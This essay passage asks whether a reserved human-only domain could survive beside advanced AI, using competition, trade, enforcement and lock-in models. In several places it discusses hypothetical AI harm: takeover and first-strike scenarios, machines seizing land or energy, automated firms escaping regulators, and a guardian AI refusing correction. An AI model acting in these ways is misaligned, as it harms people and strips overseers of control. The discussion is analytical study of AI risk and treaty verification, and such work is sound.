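The number of India's hand weavers fell by nearly half in 24 years while the law was on their side, and their rivals were only power looms. A reserved human domain next to advanced AI would have rivals that improve much faster. The usual case for thinking that it couldn't last is an argument from competition:

1. Humans working without advanced AI produce less than an economy that uses it.
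2. Rivals who use AI therefore grow faster than the domain.
3. Once they are much richer, they have the power to take what the domain has or undercut what it sells.
4. Nobody stops them.
5. So the domain shrinks or ends.

The claim about productivity follows almost directly from the definition of advanced AI, but how much it matters depends on what the rule reserves for humans. An island that bans AI from its farms, clinics and council gives up most of what AI could add to its output. A country that reserves only criminal sentencing for humans gives up almost nothing, while one that reserves a bottleneck such as its docks holds back its whole economy. The argument therefore applies mainly to reserved territory and reserved bottleneck work.

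The argument also leaves out motive. A rival that could take an island may not want to, and much of the dispute about whether human domains could survive is about what powerful AI would want.

### How fast the domain's share falls

Suppose a domain starts with half of world output and grows by 2% a year, while the outside economy grows by 30%. Each year the outside economy gains on the domain by a factor of 1.30/1.02, or about 1.27. After t years, the domain's share of world output is

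s(t) = 1 / (1 + (1.30/1.02)^t)

The table shows this case along with slower and faster growth outside.

| Outside growth per year | Share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 36% | 30% |
| 30% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000002% |

Starting with a larger share of world output hardly helps. If the outside economy grew 30% a year, a domain that began with 90% of world output would fall to half after nine years, then decline as the table shows.

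The people in the domain need not become poorer. After 30 years they produce 81% more than at the start. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted, a falling share of the total and an actual loss of numbers or resources. He fears that competition could slowly eliminate minds that spend resources on play, art and friendship, leaving only minds that work. He thinks that under some conditions the only remedy is a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order that can change what competition rewards. A human domain is meant to protect the same things on a smaller scale, and a falling share alone doesn't mean it has failed.

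A tiny share of output makes the domain very cheap to spare, but also cheap to seize. After 30 years of 30% growth, the outside economy could double the income of everyone in the domain for about 0.07% of its own output, which it would recover in roughly a day of growth. If the domain spends 5% of its output on defence, outspending it ten to one would have cost the outside economy half its output at the start. Thirty years later, it would cost 0.035%, so the domain's survival would depend less on what its residents do and more on what outsiders decide.

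If outsiders want the domain's land, its share of output is a poor measure of what they give up by leaving it alone. A domain that covers half the Earth's land still covers half when its share of output is 0.07%. Outsiders lose whatever they could have produced there, and that amount rises as their methods improve.

Growth of 30% a year can't continue for long on one planet. If the outside economy's energy use rose in line with its output, within about 40 years it would need as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. More efficient machines would postpone this, but eventually either growth slows and the domain's share shrinks more slowly, or the machines have to get energy from space or from land they had left alone.

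Residents could keep up by owning part of the outside economy. If they held 1% of it, their holding would yield about 14 times as much as the domain itself after 30 years. But they could collect that income only while outsiders respected their property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence as AI replaces them, cites work by Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) on how this might fail. AI systems could multiply so quickly that people couldn't afford necessities, and people might also be too weak to defend what they own.

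### Two states with a reservation to lose

States could preserve human domains if they all accepted slower growth. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each reserve a large part of the economy for humans. People in each state value the reservation at 6 points a year. A state that drops it loses those 6 points but gains 4 in income. If only one state drops its reservation, that state gains another 4 from being ahead, and the other loses 5 from being behind. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

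| | B keeps its reservation | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its reservation** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A drops it** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps its reservation, A does better by dropping its own, because it gets 8 instead of 6. If B drops its reservation, A should still drop its own, because it gets 4 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both drop their reservations and get 4, when they could have had 6 by keeping them.

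Different payoffs can change the result. If being ahead adds only 1 point, a state that drops its reservation alone gets 5, so each state will keep its reservation as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A state that expects its rival to drop will still drop too. If being behind also subtracts only 1 point, a state that keeps its reservation alone gets 5, which is better than the 4 it would get by following its rival. It then has no reason to drop, whatever its rival does. The same is true if people value the reservation at 10 points and the other payoffs keep their original values. A penalty for dropping would also help, if anyone could impose it.

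States would tend to open weapons design, energy and logistics to AI first, because falling behind rivals in these fields is dangerous. They could reserve midwifery for humans without being endangered by a rival that used machines for it.

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it had little to lose by holding back alone. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a large secret programme for about two decades.

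Secret programmes matter because states play this game every year. Each can threaten to drop its reservation if the other does, so a state that cheats gets 8 points a year until its rival finds out and 4 a year after that. If states value each year's payoff 10% less than the one before, a state gains from cheating only if the cheating stays secret for at least seven years. But at the growth rates used above, a state that cheated for six years would have an economy more than four times the size of its rival's, and the rival's threat might no longer deter it.

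How often states face such payoffs is part of an old dispute about technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) as arguing that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices locally for a time. The paper also cites MacInnes and colleagues (2024) for the claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

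Historians of technology tend to credit people with more control over it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that governments, companies and organised groups steer innovations by encouraging some and resisting others. It cites Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), which holds that even military technologies are not inevitable. Both sides could cite Japan. From the 1600s its rulers kept out most foreigners and let gun-making dwindle, which was safe while no rival could easily reach them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within two decades Japan was conscripting a modern army.

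Dafoe's theory allows for small exceptions, because competition can determine what the most powerful states look like without removing everyone who lives differently. But a reserved domain is meant to be permanent, and in that summary Dafoe's exceptions last only "temporarily". Japan's exception lasted two centuries, but an economy growing by 30% a year would change as much in a decade or two as the world did in that time.

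### From wealth to power

A rich neighbour doesn't always take what it could. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868, and neither Switzerland nor Austria has annexed it. Iraq seized oil-rich Kuwait in August 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Small states survive partly because they have little worth taking, and partly because larger states sometimes defend them. A human domain might have valuable land, and any guardian would have to keep up with the outside economy to defend it.

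Rivals can also destroy a domain without attacking it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, starting with harm from technology that many people built and nobody is mainly accountable for. In one of its stories, companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it manage staff, and those that hold back fall behind. Mostly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin trading with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it. These firms replace their remaining workers, who receive generous pensions, and sell people excellent goods at very low prices.

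Regulators can't follow what the companies do, and courts struggle to find harm when customers are getting bargains. By the time people realise that the companies' aims don't include human survival, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The web of companies gradually uses up or ruins things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

This is only a story, and it requires regulators everywhere to fail for years while their citizens still have votes and money. But it shows how the argument from competition could work without an aggressor. A human domain might keep every machine off its land and still lose its rivers to a mine upstream, and the island's ferry-port inspectors can't stop polluted air by searching crates.

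### Would powerful AI spare the domain?

If humans still ran the outside economy, they might leave a human domain alone for the reasons they leave monasteries alone. It is much less clear whether AI systems would do so if they were in charge. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' argument that the Solar System is so large that superintelligent machines would have no use for the Earth.

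Yudkowsky argues that the machines won't leave sunlight for the Earth just because they can spare it. If they built a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light, leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would reduce their energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same fraction of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can afford it.

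This argument shows only that humans' small needs are no reason to expect help from machines that don't care about them at all. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, and that an AI that cared about humans could easily look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Machines that cared could provide this even if the Solar System were small.

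*But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the same subject, argues that such machines might use living things as fuel. It estimates roughly, from memory, that burning the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls there in a day. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would give the machines a one-time gain of about ten days of sunlight. A machine would have reason to do this only if it put almost no value on life or was in a great hurry.

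The opposing view is that very slight concern for humans could be enough to preserve a human domain. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers try, with partial success, to make them care about people. This might leave even very powerful successors with some mild goodwill, much as most humans wouldn't want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if leaving it alone were safe and required almost no sacrifice. On this view, humans would probably survive but permanently lose control of nearly everything outside their domain.

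The two sides agree on the arithmetic. Machines willing to give up one billionth of their energy to keep the Earth alive would leave the gap in the shell around the Sun, since it would take less than half of that, but machines willing to give up nothing would not. The two sides disagree about whether training leaves AI with a tiny amount of concern for humans or none at all, and nobody can measure this yet because the AI in question doesn't exist.

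One objection to the hopeful view is that humans might be one of countless things, including earlier generations of AI, that the machines could preserve for a billionth of their energy. But humans made the first machines, which could make them a more obvious cause than a stranger asking Arnault for $77. Disagreement among the machines is a bigger problem. If most of them cared slightly about humans and one did not, that one could take the land unless the others thought it was worth stopping. Yudkowsky expects at least some AI to want all the sunlight, because companies train their models to persist with hard problems and would replace an easygoing one.

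Even machines with goodwill toward humans might not preserve a reserved domain. By Yudkowsky's figures, human bodies need only about one 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, not counting losses in growing food. Machines that cared very little about humans could therefore move them into a habitat that uses far fewer resources than a planet, or store them as software. People would survive, but in conditions much closer to Tegmark's zoo. Humans would keep a territory they govern only if the machines valued human self-rule as well as human life, and valued it enough to give up the extra resources.

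### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a peace between humans and AI that doesn't depend on affection. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They are concerned with AI that has its own goals and is very roughly as capable as humans. Under current law, such an AI's owner may delete it at any time, so the AI and humans each have good reason to attack first.

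In the model, each side gets 1,000 points if both attack and 3,000 if they ignore each other. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A treaty can't prevent this, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Contracts for ordinary goods, such as a vaccine from an AI in return for computing time, are easier to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 points to both sides, then after 1,667 trades each has earned more than it could have won by attacking.

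The model does not account for the possibility that future gains are worth less than present ones. If the discount is large enough, no number of trades would make trading better than attacking, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total never exceeds 5,000, however long the trading lasts. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that could make its resources grow by 30% a year would value next year's gains about 23% less than today's, so it would do better to attack.

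The model's numbers are only illustrative, and the gains from trade between two fast-growing economies might grow as well, which would restore peace. But a domain that grows by 2% a year has little more to sell each year, while the alternative uses of its land keep getting more valuable. In the model, trade therefore gives the least protection to slow-growing places like a reserved domain.

Salib and Goldstein argue mainly from comparative advantage that humans will have something to sell. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty because doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost earnings. In the same way, an AI might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for something more valuable. Some work stays human in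 Restrepo's model for the same reason.

This works only if humans don't use up whatever the AI lacks. An AI short of computer chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and let humans starve. Yudkowsky raises a similar objection about land. Comparative advantage shows that two parties who both continue to exist can gain by trading, but not that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. European settlers in America could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but often preferred to take their land.

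A reserved domain would probably have little to sell. Its residents could maintain servers across the boundary, but many of them would then work in the outside economy. They could sell crafts or holidays, if anyone outside wanted them. They could also sell minerals or land, but as Salib and Goldstein point out, trade in resources protects humans only until they have handed the resources over. An island that uses only technology it can reproduce on its own buys and sells very little, so greater self-sufficiency reduces what a domain's neighbours would lose by destroying it.

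A weak domain might still have some bargaining power because war destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from any deal that gives each of them more than that. If the domain's chance of winning is only 1%, it can expect 0.8% from a war and its rival 79.2%. A deal could still benefit both, but the rival could insist on keeping 99% of everything. The domain would do better if it could make conquest less worthwhile, for instance by preparing to destroy whatever the invader came for. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic "dead hand" system that could do this, though residents might object to living near one.

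Studies of human conflict offer some support for peace through trade. In one randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the trading relied on institutions that neither side could easily abolish, and people on both sides needed food and sleep.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights for AI might not work forever, because an AI that could win a conflict against humans with trivial losses, and had nothing to gain from human work, would have no reason to cooperate. Their proposal may be most useful before any AI is that powerful, when humans could use the peace to set up something more durable. It would need an exception for reserved territory, like the ban on land sales in Tegmark's zones, because an AI with property rights could otherwise buy the land.

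### Conquest, purchase and departure

Calling a human domain "unstable" could mean that outsiders would conquer it, that they would buy it, or that its people would leave. Of these, only conquest happens entirely against the residents' will.

Under the growth model, outsiders buying the domain seems at least as likely as their conquering it. After 30 years of 30% annual growth, the outside economy could offer a hundred times the domain's annual output for all of it, spending only about 7% of one year's income. Three years later, it could offer twice as much for the same share of income.

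A domain can fail even when its people sell it freely, if they don't decide together. Landowners usually sell separately, and each sale affects the neighbours. For example, a valley might have 100 farms, where each owner gains 50 points by selling. Each sale also takes 1 point from every other owner, because it adds a noisy factory and leaves one less family at the school. Selling is always the better choice for an individual owner, but if all 100 sell, each gains 50 points and loses 99, ending up 49 points worse off than if nobody had sold.

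The residents can prevent this by banning sales or by requiring a vote of the whole valley. A vote lets them accept an offer that is good for all of them and refuse one that could succeed only by buying them out one at a time. But it can't protect grandchildren who would have wanted the valley, and residents will probably vote to accept a large enough offer eventually. That may be a reason to give future residents some protection that the present ones can't sell.

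A human domain can lose its people even if nobody wants its land. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between its founding in 1949 and 1961, many for political reasons and many because the West was richer. The government stopped them by building the Berlin Wall. A human domain could also stop people from leaving, but it would then be a prison, and it would be hard to argue that it existed for their sake.

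The island could survive even if people kept leaving. If 2% of its forty thousand people left each year, and births only matched deaths, about 21,800 would remain after 30 years and 5,300 after a century. The rate would probably fall, because the people keenest to leave would go first, leaving those who most wanted to live without AI. The island might lose too many surgeons to keep its hospital open, which would make more people leave. But a smaller population needs less land and food, and a few thousand people who want to be there may defend the boundary better than forty thousand who wonder whether they are missing out.

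## Enforcing the boundary and keeping it permanent

However attached residents are to their boundary, somebody has to make breaking it unprofitable. A person, firm or state that cares only about the payoff will respect the boundary if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the guardian detects a breach and punishes it, F is the penalty and G is the gain. If the gain is 100 and the guardian catches 5% of offenders, the penalty has to exceed 2,000.

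Growth outside the domain makes violations harder to deter every year. At 5% detection, a penalty of 20,000 is an expected loss of 1,000. If the gain from a violation starts at 100 and doubles each year, it reaches 1,600 after four years, and the penalty no longer deters. A guardian who caught 50% of offenders would deter them for only about three years longer.

Penalties are also limited, because a fine can't take more than the offender owns and a prison sentence can't last longer than the offender lives. Confiscating the proceeds is a limited deterrent, since an offender with a 95% chance of escaping still keeps 95% of them on average.

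Many people obey laws for reasons other than fear. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that if governments made advanced AI research a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A similar fall would leave the island's inspectors with far fewer farmers to watch, though this would help less if one of the remaining offenders were a powerful state.

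### What a guardian can detect

Guardians will find it easier to keep robots out of a territory than to keep AI out of decisions and desk work. A robot that harvests barley works where neighbours can see it and needs power and spare parts, while a judge can sign a machine's decision without leaving such traces. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with much physical footprint, and using a finished model usually takes far less hardware than developing one.

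Enforcers could detect more by reading people's messages and watching their screens, but such surveillance is at odds with protecting human self-rule. It may be better to test whether people have effective control over their decisions. A court could require judges to explain aloud the sentences they impose and answer questions from both sides. This would show whether a judge understood her opinion, though not where it came from.

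Colleagues are also more likely than inspectors to know what goes on in an office. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

### One state as guardian

A single state already has police, courts and the right to inspect its own territory. But the government that enforces the boundary would often gain by lifting it, and has no authority over neighbouring states.

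Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not make other countries stop, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Those estimates concern a worldwide halt, but a reserved domain doesn't require anyone else to stop. Its guardian does have to be strong enough to keep others out, which probably means using advanced AI. A large country could guard a reserved district by drawing on the machine-run economy in the rest of its territory, but an island nation that had reserved all its land would have no such economy.

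### A treaty among states

States could instead promise each other to leave the domain alone. The most detailed work on verifying AI treaties covers limits on building AI, but a domain's guardians could use many of the same tools.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the training of any model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

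Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking such limits into three tasks: watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared old ones. They expect that guardians can track new chips for some years, because only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Of the three tasks, finding undeclared chips becomes impractical first as AI comes to need less computing power. Sites with around 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable, but smaller ones are much harder to find, and the coalition's limit is about 16 H100s.

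*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on operations that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the links between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Governments could set up the human layers fairly quickly, but the technical ones still need a lot of research.

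An island that bans AI chips would be easier to inspect in one respect than a place that allows some uses of AI, because inspectors would only have to find a chip, not work out what it was doing. The island couldn't count on worldwide chip tracking, however, because an outside economy that ran on AI would have little reason to accept it. And checks designed for thousands of chips might catch a machine-run factory but miss a council that lets a model write its budget.

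Detecting a violation achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't say what the response should be. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right. Even a certain response may not deter a violation. Prussia was among the powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, yet Germany openly invaded Belgium in August 1914, and Britain, another guarantor, declared war the same day.

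Whoever enforces the treaty can also endanger the domain. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The residents should probably be one of those parties, since inspectors who can enter every building on the island could also take control of it.

### Distance

A domain that nobody could reach would not need treaties. In their Earth-Cosmos Binary, Baum and Owe insist on keeping the preserved region spatially separate, so distance is the main boundary. On Earth, the sea gives the islanders time to see a boat coming, but it can't stop a neighbour with aircraft.

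Space is a better barrier, though perhaps not by much. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how decisions made this century might shape the far future, estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. If so little energy is needed, distance would delay an attacker but hardly deter one.

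The essay also suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever first held one could keep it indefinitely. A domain that kept its technology at today's level would probably gain little from this, because it would have no weapons comparable to an attacker's.

Only a galaxy that the expansion of the universe has put out of reach would be safe from outsiders by distance alone. Its residents could still build advanced AI themselves, so the AGI-free galaxy needs a guardian.

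### An AI as guardian

An AI guardian could improve as fast as the outside economy and stop breaches before they happened, so its protection would not depend on a penalty that loses its force within a few years.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes such a system in some detail. Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted to hold off the Singularity, a period of runaway technological change, until people had worked out what kind they wanted. The nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include:

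- abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job;
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- handing over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel calls the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that blocks the Singularity forever.

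Tegmark's "gatekeeper", in Conn's summary, is a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another one. In this scenario, robots slightly less intelligent than people are everywhere, and technological progress stops permanently.

Neither the nanny nor the gatekeeper would be much use to a human domain alongside superintelligent AI. The nanny has a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, so it would soon fall behind. This inhibition is workable only because the nanny stops everyone on Earth from building anything smarter. The gatekeeper also depends on having no rival. Both would enforce a worldwide ban, whereas the guardian of a single domain would have to match the strongest AI outside it.

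The guardian of the AGI-free galaxy only has to stay ahead of the residents in capability, but *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* concedes in a footnote that it will plausibly have to do so forever. The post also favors humans becoming vastly more intelligent, provided they do so slowly and carefully, and the guardian would then have to keep improving too.

The wiki entry *Nanny AI* cites Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that building a safe nanny first requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel disputes a stronger version of this objection. He thinks a nanny would be far easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while it redesigns itself, because the nanny never has to redesign itself radically. A guardian that must outpace improving humans forever would have to, which makes it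 harder to trust.

Goertzel's nanny would also have a duty to listen when thoughtful people say it is misreading its goals. But he admits that it could misread this duty as well, and then refuse correction. He replies that the alternatives may be worse.

### Is a domain with an AI guardian still human-run?

There is a decent case that people would still govern themselves under a guardian that only enforced a ban on one technology. Iceland has no standing army and relies on its NATO allies for defence, yet it governs itself. People everywhere live within limits they never chose, and this ban would leave them free to decide almost everything else. If the guardian never interfered with schools, taxes or marriages, it might affect daily life less than a town council does.

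But unlike Icelanders, who can leave NATO, the residents of the galaxy can't dismiss a guardian whose job is to stay more capable than they are. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, the guardian's good behaviour doesn't make the residents free.

The guardian would also need to interpret the ban. The post about the galaxy asks whether people may add artificial parts to their brains until those parts do most of the thinking. It leaves the answer to the enforcing AI and predicts that the AI would make a great many subtle decisions of this kind. Over a few centuries of such rulings, the AI would in effect decide what humans were allowed to become.

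An off switch is the residents' only remedy when the guardian makes a mistake, but it also lets a persuasive outsider disable the guardian just by talking them into using it.

A guardian that keeps foreign machines out of the island needs no power over the islanders and no view into their homes, so humans can still fully run the island. A guardian that stops the islanders from building AI has to watch every workshop and overrule any vote to permit it. The islanders would then have about as much independence as a city has under a national government its residents can't vote for.

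Human guardians would have to be intrusive too. Scher's 28 possible ways of verifying a research ban include lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on work computers. The difference is that residents can replace a human police chief. That is a good reason to give people the job of policing residents, even if they do it less well.

### The singleton

A guardian that could protect the domain from all outsiders forever would have no equal, so it would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. Bostrom considers such an authority the only remedy for some forms of competition. The security of a human domain under a singleton would depend on how secure the singleton wanted it to be.

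A singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world republic, or a machine that enforces a few background rules and that people hardly notice. Bostrom also describes a moral code whose followers favour one another, so that everyone else gains by joining. If powerful outsiders adopted a code that required them to shun anyone who invaded a human domain, the domain could be safe without a ruler. Its safety would still depend on outsiders punishing one another on behalf of humans who could do little for them in return.

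Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. A singleton could end arms races and other contests that nobody can safely stay out of, which is its main advantage. The main danger is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state adopts ruinous policies, rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

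A good singleton could reduce the danger by maintaining a variety of societies, and a human domain could be one of them. The domain would preserve another way of living for others to learn from, but it couldn't offer refuge from the singleton.

### Who may change the rule

Even with a reliable guardian, somebody has to decide whether the rule may change. Lawmakers can forbid amendment altogether, as Germany's Basic Law does for the protection of human dignity and the division of the country into states. They can require the protected group's consent, as Finland does for the autonomy of the Åland islands. Likewise, under the US Constitution, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees.

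A simple model shows how much these arrangements might add. Suppose each year there is a 2% chance that the national parliament wants to repeal the rule, a separate 2% chance that the residents do, and a 0.1% chance that the constitutional order collapses.

| Kind of rule | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament alone can repeal it | 12% | Less than 1 in a billion |
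| Parliament and residents must both agree | 87% | 25% |
| Nobody can repeal it | 90% | 37% |

Over a century, dual consent protects the domain almost as well as an unamendable clause does, while still letting people correct a mistake. That protection depends on the two groups changing their minds independently. A very generous offer, or a very persuasive AI, could win over both at once. If they always changed their minds together, the residents' veto would add nothing.

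An unamendable clause also does not guarantee permanence. Germany's Basic Law allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution, and a government that has stopped obeying its courts can ignore any clause.

### Binding later generations

In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements from the dead and owe something in return. Under Jefferson's rule, a human domain would come up for renewal about five times a century.

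The case for binding successors more tightly is that admitting AI may be irreversible. Later generations can open a closed domain, but they may be unable to close it again once its people have sold land and forgotten how to run a hospital without AI. If so, a generation that admits AI binds its successors more tightly than one that keeps it out.

This argument holds for the domain as a whole, but it doesn't help a resident who is dying of a disease that machines can cure. A generation that closes the domain therefore owes its successors a way out.

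The right to leave is the best candidate for a clause that nobody may amend. Besides permission to go, people need someone outside who agrees to take them in, and enough money and schooling to manage there. They could take their savings but not their land, which would remain under the domain's rules. Anyone could then choose to leave without being able to open the domain to AI, which would still require a collective decision.

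Some decisions reserved for humans are harder to avoid than others. Patients may be able to travel to a country where machines perform surgery, but a defendant can't opt out of a human-only court. The rules for such courts therefore need more frequent review.

### Terms of 100 or 1,000 years

Fixed terms are a compromise between permanence and repeal. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* considers banning AI in the reserved galaxy for only 100 or 1,000 years. People might want AI involved in their lives after thinking about it for much longer. A fixed term would also make AI easier to define, because the definition would have to make sense for only that long.

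If a generation lasts 25 years, a term of 100 years gives about one generation in four a say. A term of 1,000 years gives one in forty a say and is effectively permanent for nearly everyone else.

The US Constitution set a fixed term, ending in 1808, during which no amendment could let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that temporary rules never end, but less so for anyone who hopes that a term will protect a domain until the last day and that people will then renew it calmly.

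A domain with a fixed term would probably start to weaken well before the term ended. Few people would train for ten years as a surgeon if machines could take over in the eleventh, and outsiders who wanted the land would only have to wait.

A better rule might have no expiry date but require two votes to repeal it, a generation apart. Sweden requires parliament to pass constitutional amendments twice, with an election in between. If the island held its votes 25 years apart, everyone who was a child at the first vote could take part in the second. Residents couldn't open the boundary in response to a single offer or panic, and they would have a generation to prepare if it did open.

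### Could AI make institutions last?

The assumed 0.1% yearly chance of collapse was optimistic. About half of the national constitutions written since 1789 have lasted less than 20 years, which implies a yearly risk of roughly 3.5%. At that rate, even an unamendable clause would have about a 3% chance of lasting a century.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could change this. Forethought's essay sets out their method for a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

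1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the means to do so, for instance by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions have kept the same goal.

Human institutions drift because their founders die and their successors read the rules differently. The essay suggests that this method would be like letting Americans summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the Constitution meant.

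The founders also wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A government that was sure of ten years in power could use them to secure another 20, and then use those to secure 40. Seven terms, each twice as long as the last, would cover 1,270 years. If each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven held would be 48%, and it would be higher if each term made the next one safer. A human domain could build up its protection in the same way, but an outside power that wanted to eliminate the domain could also use this method to stay in power.

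In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names the claim that societies could become stable for billions of years as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lasting a thousand years would be a success for a human domain, so it could benefit even if only a much weaker version of the claim is true.

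Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty binding by building all their military and police AIs to obey it. Neither could then order an attack that the treaty forbade. To trust the arrangement, each would have to inspect the other's AIs and understand their goals, which Forethought expects to become possible with future research. The residents of a human domain would struggle to do this because they have no advanced AI of their own. They would probably have to rely on someone else's word about what the AIs across the boundary would do.

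The most serious objection is that an institution that can't decay also can't easily correct its founders' errors. A court that could consult Madison after his death would have been consulting a slaveholder. In March 1861, weeks before the Civil War began, Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred later amendments from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it. If enough had, and a machine had enforced it faithfully, Americans could not have abolished slavery by constitutional amendment in 1865.

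The usual answer is to have the AI enforce only a procedure and let the residents decide the rest. It could guarantee the right to leave and the two votes a generation apart, and accept whatever the residents then decided. Residents could correct most mistakes this way, but the procedure also needs a rule about who may vote. If the founders barred uploaded people from voting and made that rule unamendable, the AI would keep enforcing it even if every other resident had come to think it unjust.

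## Lessons from protected natural areas

People have protected land for wildlife for more than 150 years, but nobody has yet had to protect a human domain from advanced AI. In a nature reserve, humans set land aside for wildlife that can't defend it, while still wanting timber, metal and farmland. Advanced AI would be in the same position toward a human domain. Satellites have recorded how humans have treated the land they set aside.

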